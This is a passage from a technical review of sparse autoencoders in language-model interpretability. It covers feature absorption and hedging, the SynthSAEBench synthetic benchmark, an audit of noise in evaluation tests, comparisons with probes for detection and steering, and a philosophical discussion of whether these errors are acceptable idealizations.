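| Tied weights | Absorption | No absorption in two toy models; inexact reconstruction when features overlapped | Absorption in language models and under a fixed budget; hedging |
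| Orthogonality penalty (OrtSAE) | Absorption and merged features | Absorption down 53% to 65% on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B; explained variance down 0.7 points on layer 20 | Hedging; false separation of features that overlap |
| Consistency penalty (C²R) | Absorption and splitting | Absorption down from 0.191 to 0.066 on Gemma-2-2B; KL score unchanged | Hedging; false separation of features that overlap |
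| Token masking | Absorption and poor transfer to new data | Lower absorption at every L0 on Pythia-160M and at two of four on Gemma-2-2B; small changes in explained variance | Hedging; absorption in SAEs that aren't nested |
| Matching pursuit | Loss of hierarchy, including absorption | Hierarchy recovered on a synthetic tree; better reconstruction on vision models | Absorption in language models; hedging |

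## Checking a claim that an objective removes the errors

A new objective can lower an SAE's absorption score without making its latents more faithful. The objective may have increased hedging, as the inner levels of a nested SAE can. The score may also have fallen because the new SAE has a higher L0, or because fewer of its latents ever fire. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained nested SAEs without masking. On Gemma-2-2B, raising the L0 of these SAEs from 20 to 40 reduced absorption by a larger proportion than OrtSAE or C²R did at a fixed L0. Many other test scores also depend strongly on sparsity, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing methods at several L0 values.

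Even with matched settings, the difference between two SAEs may be noise, and the tests may not measure what their names suggest. Synthetic data with known features help with the second problem, because we can compare each latent directly with the feature it should represent.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions are random, with a small adjustment to reduce their overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbor averages about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

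Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can occur only with its parent, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. Features also have weak random correlations. To generate an input, the program draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set to give it the intended frequency. An input has 34 active features on average.

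The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow. Since the most frequent features are at the tops of the trees, a dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent would include all 2,688 parents but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the lowest level. Parents whose children have latents are then at risk of absorption, and parents whose children lack latents are at risk of hedging.

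The benchmark has two main quality scores. The feature-matching score pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then averages over the $L$ latents:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \lvert d_j \cdot w_{\pi(j)} \rvert.$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $w_{\pi(j)}$ is the direction of the feature paired with that latent. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the score averages cosine similarities. The F1 score instead treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its decoder direction and averages F1 over the latents.

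Neither score isolates absorption or hedging. We can see how they respond by applying them to the earlier two-feature examples, in which the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%:

| Latent | Similarity to its feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent that mixes in a missing child | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Parent's latent under full absorption | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Child's latent under full absorption | 0.71 | 1.00 |

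Hedging barely lowers the similarity and doesn't affect F1. Absorption lowers the parent's F1 and the child's similarity. If the parent were slightly stronger than the child, the child's decoder would be closer to the parent, so the benchmark would score the child's latent as a parent detector, with an F1 of only 0.33. A new objective could therefore raise both averages by reducing absorption while making hedging somewhat worse.

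### Results by training method

*SynthSAEBench* compares five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each:

| Training method | Feature matching and F1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nested BatchTopK | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| L1 | Poor | Poor |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |

Nested SAEs lost much of their lead at the lowest L0 values, where many of their latents almost never fired. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision for every method.

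No method came close to perfect recovery. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the information was available to a linear classifier. Chanin (2026) scored 35 SAEs of these five kinds in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found feature-matching scores between 0.56 and 0.79. The synthetic activations are constructed as sums of fixed directions, so these failures can't be due to the linear-feature assumption being wrong.

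Later work has raised the F1 score. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post by a developer of the benchmark, describes leaving an AI model to improve SAEs on it. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day. In a comment, Bussmann reported 0.989 from a method that switches off active latents if removing them wouldn't hurt reconstruction. His method runs after training and leaves the decoder unchanged, so it cannot remove hedging from the decoder directions. Because an automated search can try many changes against one set of synthetic data, some of its gains may apply only to those data.

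### Matching pursuit and overlapping features

Matching pursuit reconstructs these activations well partly by activating latents whose features are absent from the input. Suppose an input contains a feature that has no latent. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to that feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. Activating that direction's latent is a false detection, but it removes about 2% of the squared error caused by the feature that has no latent.

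With fewer dimensions, directions overlap more, so such false detections remove more error. In 256 dimensions, the same calculation gives a similarity of about 0.23 and a reduction in error of about 5%. *SynthSAEBench* varies the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and finds the predicted pattern. As overlap increased, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but had worse feature-matching and F1 scores, while the other SAEs explained less variance. An ordinary encoder gives each latent one fixed direction, so it has less freedom than matching pursuit to fit the error that the other latents leave.

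### How far the ranking depends on the synthetic data

We expect nested SAEs to do well on data whose features mostly form trees, since their loss protects general latents from specific ones. *SynthSAEBench* includes a test with deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. Nearly all the features in that test belong to a tree, and the ranking of methods was about the same. A test without trees would be more informative, because it would show how much of the nested SAEs' lead comes from the hierarchy.

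The paper also varies the strength of the random correlations. As the correlations got stronger, every kind of SAE except the nested one explained more variance, while F1 fell slightly. We would expect this if SAEs mix correlated features to improve reconstruction. Feature matching showed no clear trend.

However, the correlations were weak throughout. Based on how they were generated, the correlations between features' random numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.05 by default. A safeguard that keeps the correlation matrix valid limits this to about 0.08 even at the strongest setting. By contrast, the five-feature model in *Sparse but Wrong* used correlations of 0.4. We therefore can't conclude much from the small effects about hedging between strongly correlated features that aren't parent and child.

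The ranking changed when feature strengths varied more widely. F1 fell for every method, and L1 SAEs had the best feature-matching score at the highest variation. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that we don't know which setting is closest to a language model. It describes the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when features are linear is unlikely to work on a real model.

That argument is reasonable for general-purpose SAEs but weaker for a method that relies on structure the benchmark lacks. For example, Costa and colleagues designed matching-pursuit SAEs for hierarchies in which sibling features have overlapping directions, but siblings in *SynthSAEBench* overlap no more than unrelated features do.

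### An audit of the language-model tests

In a 2026 paper, Chanin audited six of the tests in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues. He ran each test five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAE never changed, any difference between runs was noise in the test.

If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs with one score each must differ by about $3.93s$ before we can be 95% confident that the difference isn't evaluation noise. The multiplier is larger than the usual 2.77 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

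| Test | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-latent probing, default version | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| One-latent probing, sae-probes version | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents removed | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents removed | 0.021 | 0.083 |

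The sae-probes version uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the probe's regularization by cross-validation.

Chanin also followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. TPP scores fell during training whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed only ten. Chanin regards this as a clear sign that the tests are faulty, since the falling scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse. But absorption also increased with training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, so scores on a valid test of whether concepts stay separate might fall too.

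The comparison with known features is stronger evidence against the two tests. Chanin built synthetic versions of the tests and checked whether they ranked the 35 SAEs in the same order as the feature-matching score. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with ten removed, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activations, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. For TPP with ten latents removed, the correlation was −0.03. One-latent probing had a higher correlation, 0.70, for single features that the SAE was wide enough to represent.

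Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, which weakens several earlier claims. Nested SAEs led on five tests in the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, and two of those were SCR and TPP. Higher SCR scores were also part of the case for C²R and for training on less data. SCR and TPP give conflicting results on how to weight the levels of a nested SAE, which is less puzzling if neither measures quality reliably.

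The audit leaves out the absorption test because it diagnoses one error rather than measuring overall quality, so we have no comparable noise threshold for that test. Jin and colleagues' interval of ±0.024 for five BatchTopK SAEs allows a rough estimate. Depending on how they calculated that interval, two single-seed SAEs with the same variation would need to differ by about 0.08 to 0.11 for the difference to exceed noise. Their nested SAEs varied much less, so a single threshold won't suit every comparison.

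### A gain of 0.02 from one seed

Suppose someone reports that a new objective raises one-latent probing accuracy from 0.72 to 0.74, with one SAE per method and one evaluation of each. On the default test, this gain of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.035, so evaluation noise could explain it. On the sae-probes version, the same gain is five times that version's threshold.

The threshold also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the default test on three others, and the same formula gives thresholds of about 0.016 for a Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents, 0.024 for one on GPT-2 small and 0.012 for one on Llama 3.1 8B. A gain of 0.02 would exceed the threshold for two of the four SAEs.

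Averaging repeated evaluations helps. With the noise from the first SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 0.020 for three evaluations per SAE and 0.016 for four. (The paper's rounded multipliers for several seeds are lower than its formula implies.)

Repeated evaluations don't show whether the gain would persist after retraining. Chanin trained four versions of a nested SAE with three seeds each. On default one-latent probing, the choice of SAE version accounted for 5% of the variation in scores, compared with 71% for the training seed, and a different version scored best with each seed. Even when probing was done with sae-probes, the choice of SAE version accounted for only 27%. The new objective might have a larger effect than the differences among those four versions, but one training run per method isn't enough to show that.

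Even a reliable gain in probing accuracy would be weak evidence about the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, five-latent probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857. Probing uses only which latents fire and how strongly, so it cannot detect that a child latent's decoder direction has absorbed the parent feature, or that a latent's decoder direction contains part of a missing feature.

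### Independent tests

David Chanin wrote the audit alone. He is first author of the papers that named absorption and hedging and of *SynthSAEBench*, so the audit checks tests against synthetic data that he helped design. He also co-authored the benchmark that introduced SCR and TPP, and he used both tests to evaluate balanced nested SAEs. His criticism of the two tests is more credible because it counts against this earlier work, but that is no evidence that the synthetic data is realistic.

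Other groups, including Bussmann and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, have found absorption in SAEs they trained themselves, although they measured it with the shared benchmark. The measurements of hedging degree in Gemma-2-2B come from Chanin and his co-authors.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a separate synthetic test. They generated activations from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, and JumpReLU and nested SAEs also recovered almost none, though each of these SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

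Their features fired independently and every feature could have its own latent, so neither hierarchy nor a lack of latents explains the failures. The test is also much harder than *SynthSAEBench* in one respect, because it puts 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, where a direction's nearest neighbor typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36. Even with known directions, recovering the active features takes about 100 measurements by the compressed-sensing estimate $k \log(d/k)$, so 100 dimensions are barely enough. The same estimate for *SynthSAEBench* is about 210, well below its 768 dimensions. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible, but we don't know how far the failures generalize to less crowded activations.

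Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* data and got a different ranking. Nested SAEs came last, with similarity scores of 0.309 and 0.375, while TopK came first, with 0.644 and 0.825. This is not a failed replication, because the original comparison didn't include TopK and the two papers used different settings and measures. But the nested SAEs' lead may depend on the training settings and the measure used. Korznikov and colleagues developed OrtSAE, a competitor to nested SAEs, so both groups have a stake in the ranking.

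On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had partly random weights. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but up to 36% of its squared length could be learned, far more than the "short" latent needed to absorb its first letter. The comparison is still a useful control, because if a test cannot separate a new SAE from a partly random one, a good score on it is poor evidence that the new SAE recovers the network's features.

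### A checking procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a new objective removes the errors could proceed as follows:

1. Train the new SAE and an ordinary one with the same width, text and number of tokens, at several L0 values. Count every active latent towards L0, and compare how many latents ever fire.
2. Train each version with at least three random seeds, and compare the gap between methods with the spread between seeds.
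3. Measure both errors. Report the main latents' F1 alongside the absorption score, so that less selective latents don't look like an improvement. Measure hedging degree with the same number of added latents for both methods. In a nested SAE, add them to the innermost level, because latents further out cannot supply what the inner reconstruction lacks.
4. Test on known features. For absorption, compare how often a parent's latent fires when the child is present and when it is absent. For hedging, measure how much of each missing child's direction the parent's decoder contains. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so average the signed values over many pairs. Repeat the test with stronger correlations and with no hierarchy.
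5. Repeat the comparison on more than one layer and more than one language model, with a partly random SAE as a control. If the gain appears only on synthetic data, it may depend on a structure that the language model doesn't have.

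## Deciding whether the errors are harmless idealizations

Absorption and hedging may lead users of an SAE to false conclusions about the network, or they may be harmless simplifications, like treating the Earth as a single point when calculating its orbit. Science relies on many models that are false in known ways, so measuring these errors doesn't settle whether they matter.

### When a false model is acceptable

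Philosophers call such a simplification an idealization, which *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) distinguishes three types, each with its own justification. Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to solve, minimalist idealization keeps only the most important factors, and multiple-models idealization uses several models that need not agree.

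McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) is the usual source for the view that a simplification is justified if scientists can later remove it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, illustrate this view with Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignored relativity. Physicists knew that neither simplification was strictly accurate. Sommerfeld later added relativistic corrections that refined the energy levels. His version gave the same results as Bohr's when the electron moved much more slowly than light, so physicists could say where it was safe to ignore relativity. Luo and Chua connect this practice with the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears once the idealizations are removed.

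Not everyone accepts that idealizations need correcting. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization* (2019), doubt that scientists can simply reverse the steps that produced a model. Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that science cannot function without idealizations, some of which are permanent. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* (2011), argues that even idealizations outside the "harmless" kind can help to explain. Luo and Chua take a middle position, arguing that although nobody has a complete representation of the world to compare a model with, comparing it with a somewhat more realistic model can still show how far to trust it.

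Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that the purpose of a model also matters. Biologists often assume an infinitely large population, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. The assumption is acceptable in a study of natural selection but not in a study of drift. In an account of all the important influences on a trait, it is acceptable only if drift contributed little.

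These accounts suggest four questions to ask about a falsehood in a model:

- Do the model's users know what is false?
- Can they put a limit on its effects?
- Can they correct it, at least in part, and see what changes?
- Does it leave the question they are asking unaffected?

If the answer to the last question is yes, a falsehood can be acceptable even when nobody can correct it. But users usually need to know something about the falsehood and its effects to tell whether it affects their question.

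### Assumptions and biased estimates

The linear-feature assumption is a good candidate for an idealization because researchers adopt it knowingly, and it may be useful even if networks only roughly satisfy it. Absorption and hedging, by contrast, are errors that SAEs acquire in training. Researchers don't choose to assume that "short" doesn't begin with S, or that the direction for a linked file should include part of the direction for a stylesheet.

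Absorption and hedging count as estimation errors mainly because they occur even when every activation is an exact sum of a few fixed directions, as in the toy models and *SynthSAEBench*. The assumption about the activations is true in such data, so the errors must come from how the SAE estimates the directions. They are statistical biases, since they result from minimizing the training loss and not from a shortage of data. This doesn't show that the assumption is true of language models, where a false assumption could cause further errors.

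One reply is that choosing a sparse code is a deliberate simplification. Someone who trains an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50 knows that the network may have far more than 16,000 features and that more than 50 may be active on a token. Statisticians do something similar when they shrink estimates towards zero, accepting some bias to reduce variance. On this view, absorption and hedging are errors accepted in exchange for a short description.

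Someone who trains an SAE chooses the sparsity constraint but can't tell from that choice which errors it will cause. For example, a user who sets L0 to 59 can't infer that the "starts with S" latent will miss "short". By contrast, a biologist who assumes an infinite population knows that the assumption removes drift everywhere. Users can now know that absorption probably affects their SAE, but they still don't know which inputs it affects.

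The reply is even weaker for hedging. A review of *Idealization and the Aims of Science* explains Potochnik's distinction between abstraction, which leaves some properties out, and idealization, which represents something as having a property that it lacks. Someone who trains a narrow SAE intends an abstraction, a dictionary of the most important features that leaves out the rest. But because of hedging, the omitted features change the directions of the remaining latents, so the SAE also misrepresents the features it keeps, an error the person did not choose.

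A sparse code can be a deliberate idealization and still have unintended effects, so we have to apply the four questions to those effects separately.

### Exceptions that the label leaves out

Absorption can be harmless for someone who uses only the autoencoder's output, because the reconstruction can remain perfect. In the two-feature proof, the output is correct at every degree of absorption.

The effect on a latent's firing has no such limit. Suppose a "mammal" latent misses only "pig" and "cow", which make up 5% of mammal mentions in ordinary text. Its recall there is 95%. In a collection of farming reports, those two animals might make up 80% of the mentions, and the same latent would have a recall of 20%. An absorption rate measured on one set of inputs therefore doesn't limit the number of misses on another. The label "mammal" doesn't reveal these misses, and Chanin and colleagues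 call the result an interpretability illusion.

Users can correct absorption if they know what to look for. One way is to find the latents that have absorbed a property and count their firings as well. Another follows from the perfect reconstruction. The parent's decoder direction in the proof is still $f_1$, so when both features are present, projecting the output onto it gives

$$\hat a \cdot d_1 = (f_1 + f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1,$$

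even if the parent's latent is inactive. The parent's strength is therefore still available from the output.

However, the projection also picks up unrelated latents whose directions happen to overlap with the parent's. If 59 latents were active in 2,304 dimensions, all firing at strength 1 in random directions, the interference would typically be about $\sqrt{59/2304}$, or 0.16. That is small compared with a parent at strength 1, but it means the projection is almost never exactly zero, so the user has to choose a threshold. The result is a linear detector much like a probe, which no longer relies on whether a particular latent fires.

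### Directions that include something else

Hedging changes a latent's direction by mixing in other features. Users may know that this happens in general, but they can't look up which features were mixed in, because those features have no latents in the dictionary. With absorption, however, the missing part of the parent feature is in another latent's decoder, where a search can find it.

In the toy models, we could calculate how far a missing feature tilts a latent because we knew how often the two features occur together. For a language model, we know neither how many features are missing nor how they are correlated, so we can't limit the total tilt in a comparable way.

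Correcting hedging requires adding latents, though for a strict child feature this may replace hedging with absorption. Chanin and colleagues' measure of hedging degree is a partial correction of the kind Luo and Chua describe, since it compares an SAE with a slightly less simplified version of itself.

Using several SAEs together might help. A narrow SAE and a wide one partly resemble the models in a multiple-models idealization, since each is more reliable about something different. If the "mammal" latent in the narrow SAE fires on "pig" and its counterpart in the wide SAE doesn't, absorption is a likely explanation. If the two latents have different decoder directions, the narrow SAE's latent may include a feature that has its own latent in the wide one. The comparison is informative only if users can match the latents, and it can miss an error that both SAEs share.

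### Summaries and hypotheses

Neither error does much harm to someone who wants a compact summary of activations. Absorption makes the summary shorter, and hedging makes it more accurate on average. The errors are riskier when people read the summary to learn what the text is about. If the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", a reader can still infer the first letter. But if the latent for a drug has absorbed "toxic substance", a reader who has never heard of the drug won't learn from the active latents that the text concerns something toxic.

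Researchers can also use a dictionary to generate hypotheses that they then test in other ways. A wrong hypothesis wastes a test, so they can tolerate many errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives two examples in which latents led to correct conclusions about datasets.

One case involved CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on many sentences labelled grammatical, and these often looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled examples, a classifier using only this latent did better than logistic regression on the activations.

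The other dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two surprisingly well, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI text more often ended in a period and the human text in a space.

In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary logistic-regression classifier would have led them to the same problem. The examples show that an imperfect dictionary can help researchers find good hypotheses, but not that they needed one. Kantamneni and colleagues still see a practical advantage in using dictionaries, because websites and tools for labelling latents already exist, and a theoretical one, because a dictionary can separate several relevant properties that a single classifier combines. Absorption still limits this use, because researchers may never consider a hypothesis about a general property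 if the general latent is inactive on the relevant examples.

### Detection compared with probes

In detection, a missed case is a wrong answer to the user's question. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with detection on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic-regression classifier on those latents. They compared it with methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and small neural networks.

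They then simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having SAE classifiers available slightly lowered average performance. SAE classifiers also gave no meaningful advantage when training data were scarce or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better when training data were mislabelled and often did worse when the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs.

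Overall, when all the classifiers used the last token of each text, SAE classifiers beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE classifiers use each latent's highest activation across the text. It fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also use the whole text.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with a larger set of concepts. It compared methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the automatically generated labels of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote examples of each. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the user's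 instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
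| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not applicable | 0.615 |

The SAE latent chosen by its label is far behind the best method in detection, but the gap shrinks from 0.247 to 0.025 when Wu and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the latent. About 90% of the gap therefore seems to come from choosing the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the automatic labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

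### Whether the two errors cause the poor results

Chanin and colleagues suspect hedging may be a core reason SAEs do worse than supervised methods. Absorption is another plausible cause, since it lowers recall. But neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of absorption or hedging, and some of the results suggest other explanations.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width made little difference to the classifiers, while a higher L0 helped. We would expect a higher L0 to help if absorption or an overly tight budget caused the poor performance, but it could also help simply because more active latents preserve more information. Greater width should increase absorption and reduce hedging, so its small effect may mean that the two changes cancel or that neither matters much for these tasks.

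They also compared eight kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The newer kinds did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newest kind, the nested SAE, has much less absorption, so we would expect a clearer gain if absorption were the main problem. However, these classifiers could use 16 latents, so they could combine a general latent with some of the specific latents that had absorbed the same property. Nested SAEs did have an advantage in tests with a single latent, where this is impossible.

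The cause of a particular failure can be hard to identify. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. These results fit two explanations. If Gemma-2-9B has one feature for living rooms in every language, a French latent may have absorbed it. If the model represents the English phrase separately, the latent is correct and the label is too broad.

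Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the network's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage, so a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe. A probe learns from labels for the exact property in question, while an SAE learns its latents without labels for any property. If an SAE does worse than a probe, that is a good reason to use the probe when labels are available, but only weak evidence about what is wrong with the SAE.

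*SynthSAEBench* makes the suspicion more plausible, because SAEs also detect properties less well than probes there, even though the linear-feature assumption holds. But that gap reflects the combined effect of absorption, hedging and every other fault of the trained SAEs. One could measure each error's contribution by correcting the affected latents one error at a time and repeating the detection test.

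### Steering with a latent

Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction intact, so adding that direction to steer a model should have the intended effect. Using the same latent to suppress a property is less reliable. Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero does nothing on "short", where it is already zero, and setting the "short" latent to zero removes information about the whole word along with information about its first letter.

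Hedging affects steering directly. In the single-latent example, the decoder direction is $0.97 f_1 + 0.23 f_2$, where $f_1$ is the parent feature and $f_2$ is the child. Steering along it at four times the parent's usual strength adds about 3.9 of the parent and 0.9 of the child, which is nearly as much of the child as in an input that contains it. Whether this changes the output depends on how the later layers respond.

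The AxBench scores don't show that hedging is why SAEs steer poorly. The linear probe scored 0.098 on steering, below the SAE's 0.165, although it was one of the best detectors. Wu and colleagues trained the probe on labelled examples, without a dictionary that could have too few latents. A direction can therefore detect a concept well and steer poorly without hedging. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected a concept also lowered the average steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

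Other differences may have contributed. Wu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma trained to follow instructions, but the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the original model, which lacked that training. They also note an earlier experiment by a different group in which SAEs were among the best methods for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, so how well SAEs steer seems to depend on the task.

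Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later narrowed the gap in *Steering LLMs?* by using labelled data both to select latents and to describe them. They find that SAEs can then come close to LoRA on AxBench. In the original comparison, LoRA averaged 0.615 and prompting 0.894, so matching LoRA would probably still leave SAEs behind prompting. But the result suggests that much of the original deficit came from choosing and labelling latents badly, so less of it can be attributed to hedging.

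Jørgensen and Hansen also report that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering with interpretable latents, contrary to an earlier study. If so, users could choose a higher L0 for steering, which tends to reduce absorption, without losing much control over the output.

### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behavior. Researchers trace circuits of latents to explain how a network gets from an input to an answer. Both errors can affect that explanation.

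With an ideal dictionary, a circuit for naming first letters would need only one latent for S. If 150 word latents have absorbed the S feature, a complete circuit needs all of them as well as the general S latent. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a model's behavior may take many more latents than researchers expect.

Researchers would miss this problem if they simplified the circuit in the common-sense way, by keeping only the latents with the largest average effects. Removing the "short" latent changed the model's score for the right letter by about 6 on prompts with that word. If the word appears in one prompt out of 1,000, the latent's average effect is only about 0.006, so they would discard it. The remaining circuit would look simple and convincing but would fail on "short".

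The absorbed circuit is accurate on a single prompt, where the "short" latent does supply the letter. It becomes misleading if the researcher concludes that the network has a special mechanism for spelling "short". Earman's rule applies here because the apparent mechanism would disappear in a dictionary without absorption. Hedging can similarly create false connections. If the latent for linked files contains part of the stylesheet direction, it may seem to influence outputs that depend only on stylesheets. That connection would disappear once stylesheets had their own latent.

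Circuits of latents can still be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues in which such circuits helped find and remove bias in a classifier. Researchers who want to change a behavior can check whether the change worked, but those who want to describe the network's own mechanism need other evidence in addition to a successful intervention.

### Whether a latent can fail to fire

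An instrumentalist, who judges scientific models only by how well they serve their users, could object to saying that a latent "failed to fire", because this assumes there is a true feature for which it should have fired. Perhaps the network has no such feature, and the latent represents "starts with S, except in short and some other words". People use categories like this without trouble. A bookshop may keep crime novels on a separate shelf, for example, and nobody thinks the main novel shelf is defective for lacking them.

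The objection also threatens the argument from synthetic data. In the absorption proof, an activation is always 0, $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. The researchers generated these from a parent and a child, but two features that never occur together would produce exactly the same activations:

$$g_1 = f_1 \text{ on 20\% of inputs}, \qquad g_2 = f_1 + f_2 \text{ on 5\% of inputs}.$$

If these are the true features, the absorbed dictionary is correct, and the supposedly faithful one wrongly splits $g_2$ in two. The activations fit both descriptions equally well. So for a strict child with constant strengths, absorption is an error only relative to the features the researchers chose.

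This defense does not cover all of the synthetic results. If the child sometimes occurs without the parent, the activations also include $f_2$ alone. Two directions, one for the parent and one for the child, still account for all the activations, whereas mutually exclusive features would need three. If the parent's strength varies independently of the child's, the ratio between the two directions changes from input to input, and no fixed set of a few mutually exclusive features can reproduce all the activations. Partial absorption occurred in both cases, so the SAE did not learn the simpler description, which also fits the data exactly.

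The defense does not cover hedging either. In the single-latent example, the mixed latent leaves an average error of 0.038, so it is not an equally accurate description in other terms. An instrumentalist can reasonably defend it as the best summary that one latent can give under a squared loss, but a label such as "linked file" implies more than that.

Relabelling the general latent could remedy absorption, but the new label would have to list the exceptions, which may be numerous and which users would first have to discover. The instrumentalist might answer that the absorbed code is still more efficient because it uses fewer active latents, but this depends on whether we measure efficiency by active latents or by information. Once we know that a token is "short", we already know that it begins with S, so a code could include the general latent without adding information. A sparsity constraint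 still counts it as another active latent.

The objection matters less for detection than it seems to. Whether a token begins with S depends only on its spelling, and a user who relies on the latent to find such tokens will miss "short" regardless of which features the network has. This is a failure because the user wanted to find the tokens that begin with S. The objection is more serious for circuits, where the user is asking about the network itself.

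Ablating the "short" latent showed that nearly all of its effect on the spelling came from the "starts with S" direction. So when the network spelled "short", it used a direction that the probe had found from many S words. This counts against the idea that "starts with S" is a category that exists only in the minds of observers. It also explains why a dictionary that shows the shared direction would be more useful for studying how the network spells.

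That evidence cannot show that the faithful dictionary is the only correct one. The representation of "short" might be a sum of two features, one for the word and one for its first letter, or a single feature whose direction happens to have a component that later layers use to detect an initial S. The ablation would give the same result in both cases, because it shows that the component matters, but not whether it is a separate unit in the network. The result also covers only one word in one SAE, so it doesn't establish whether properties such as "deceptive" or "legal text" have shared directions that work in the same way.
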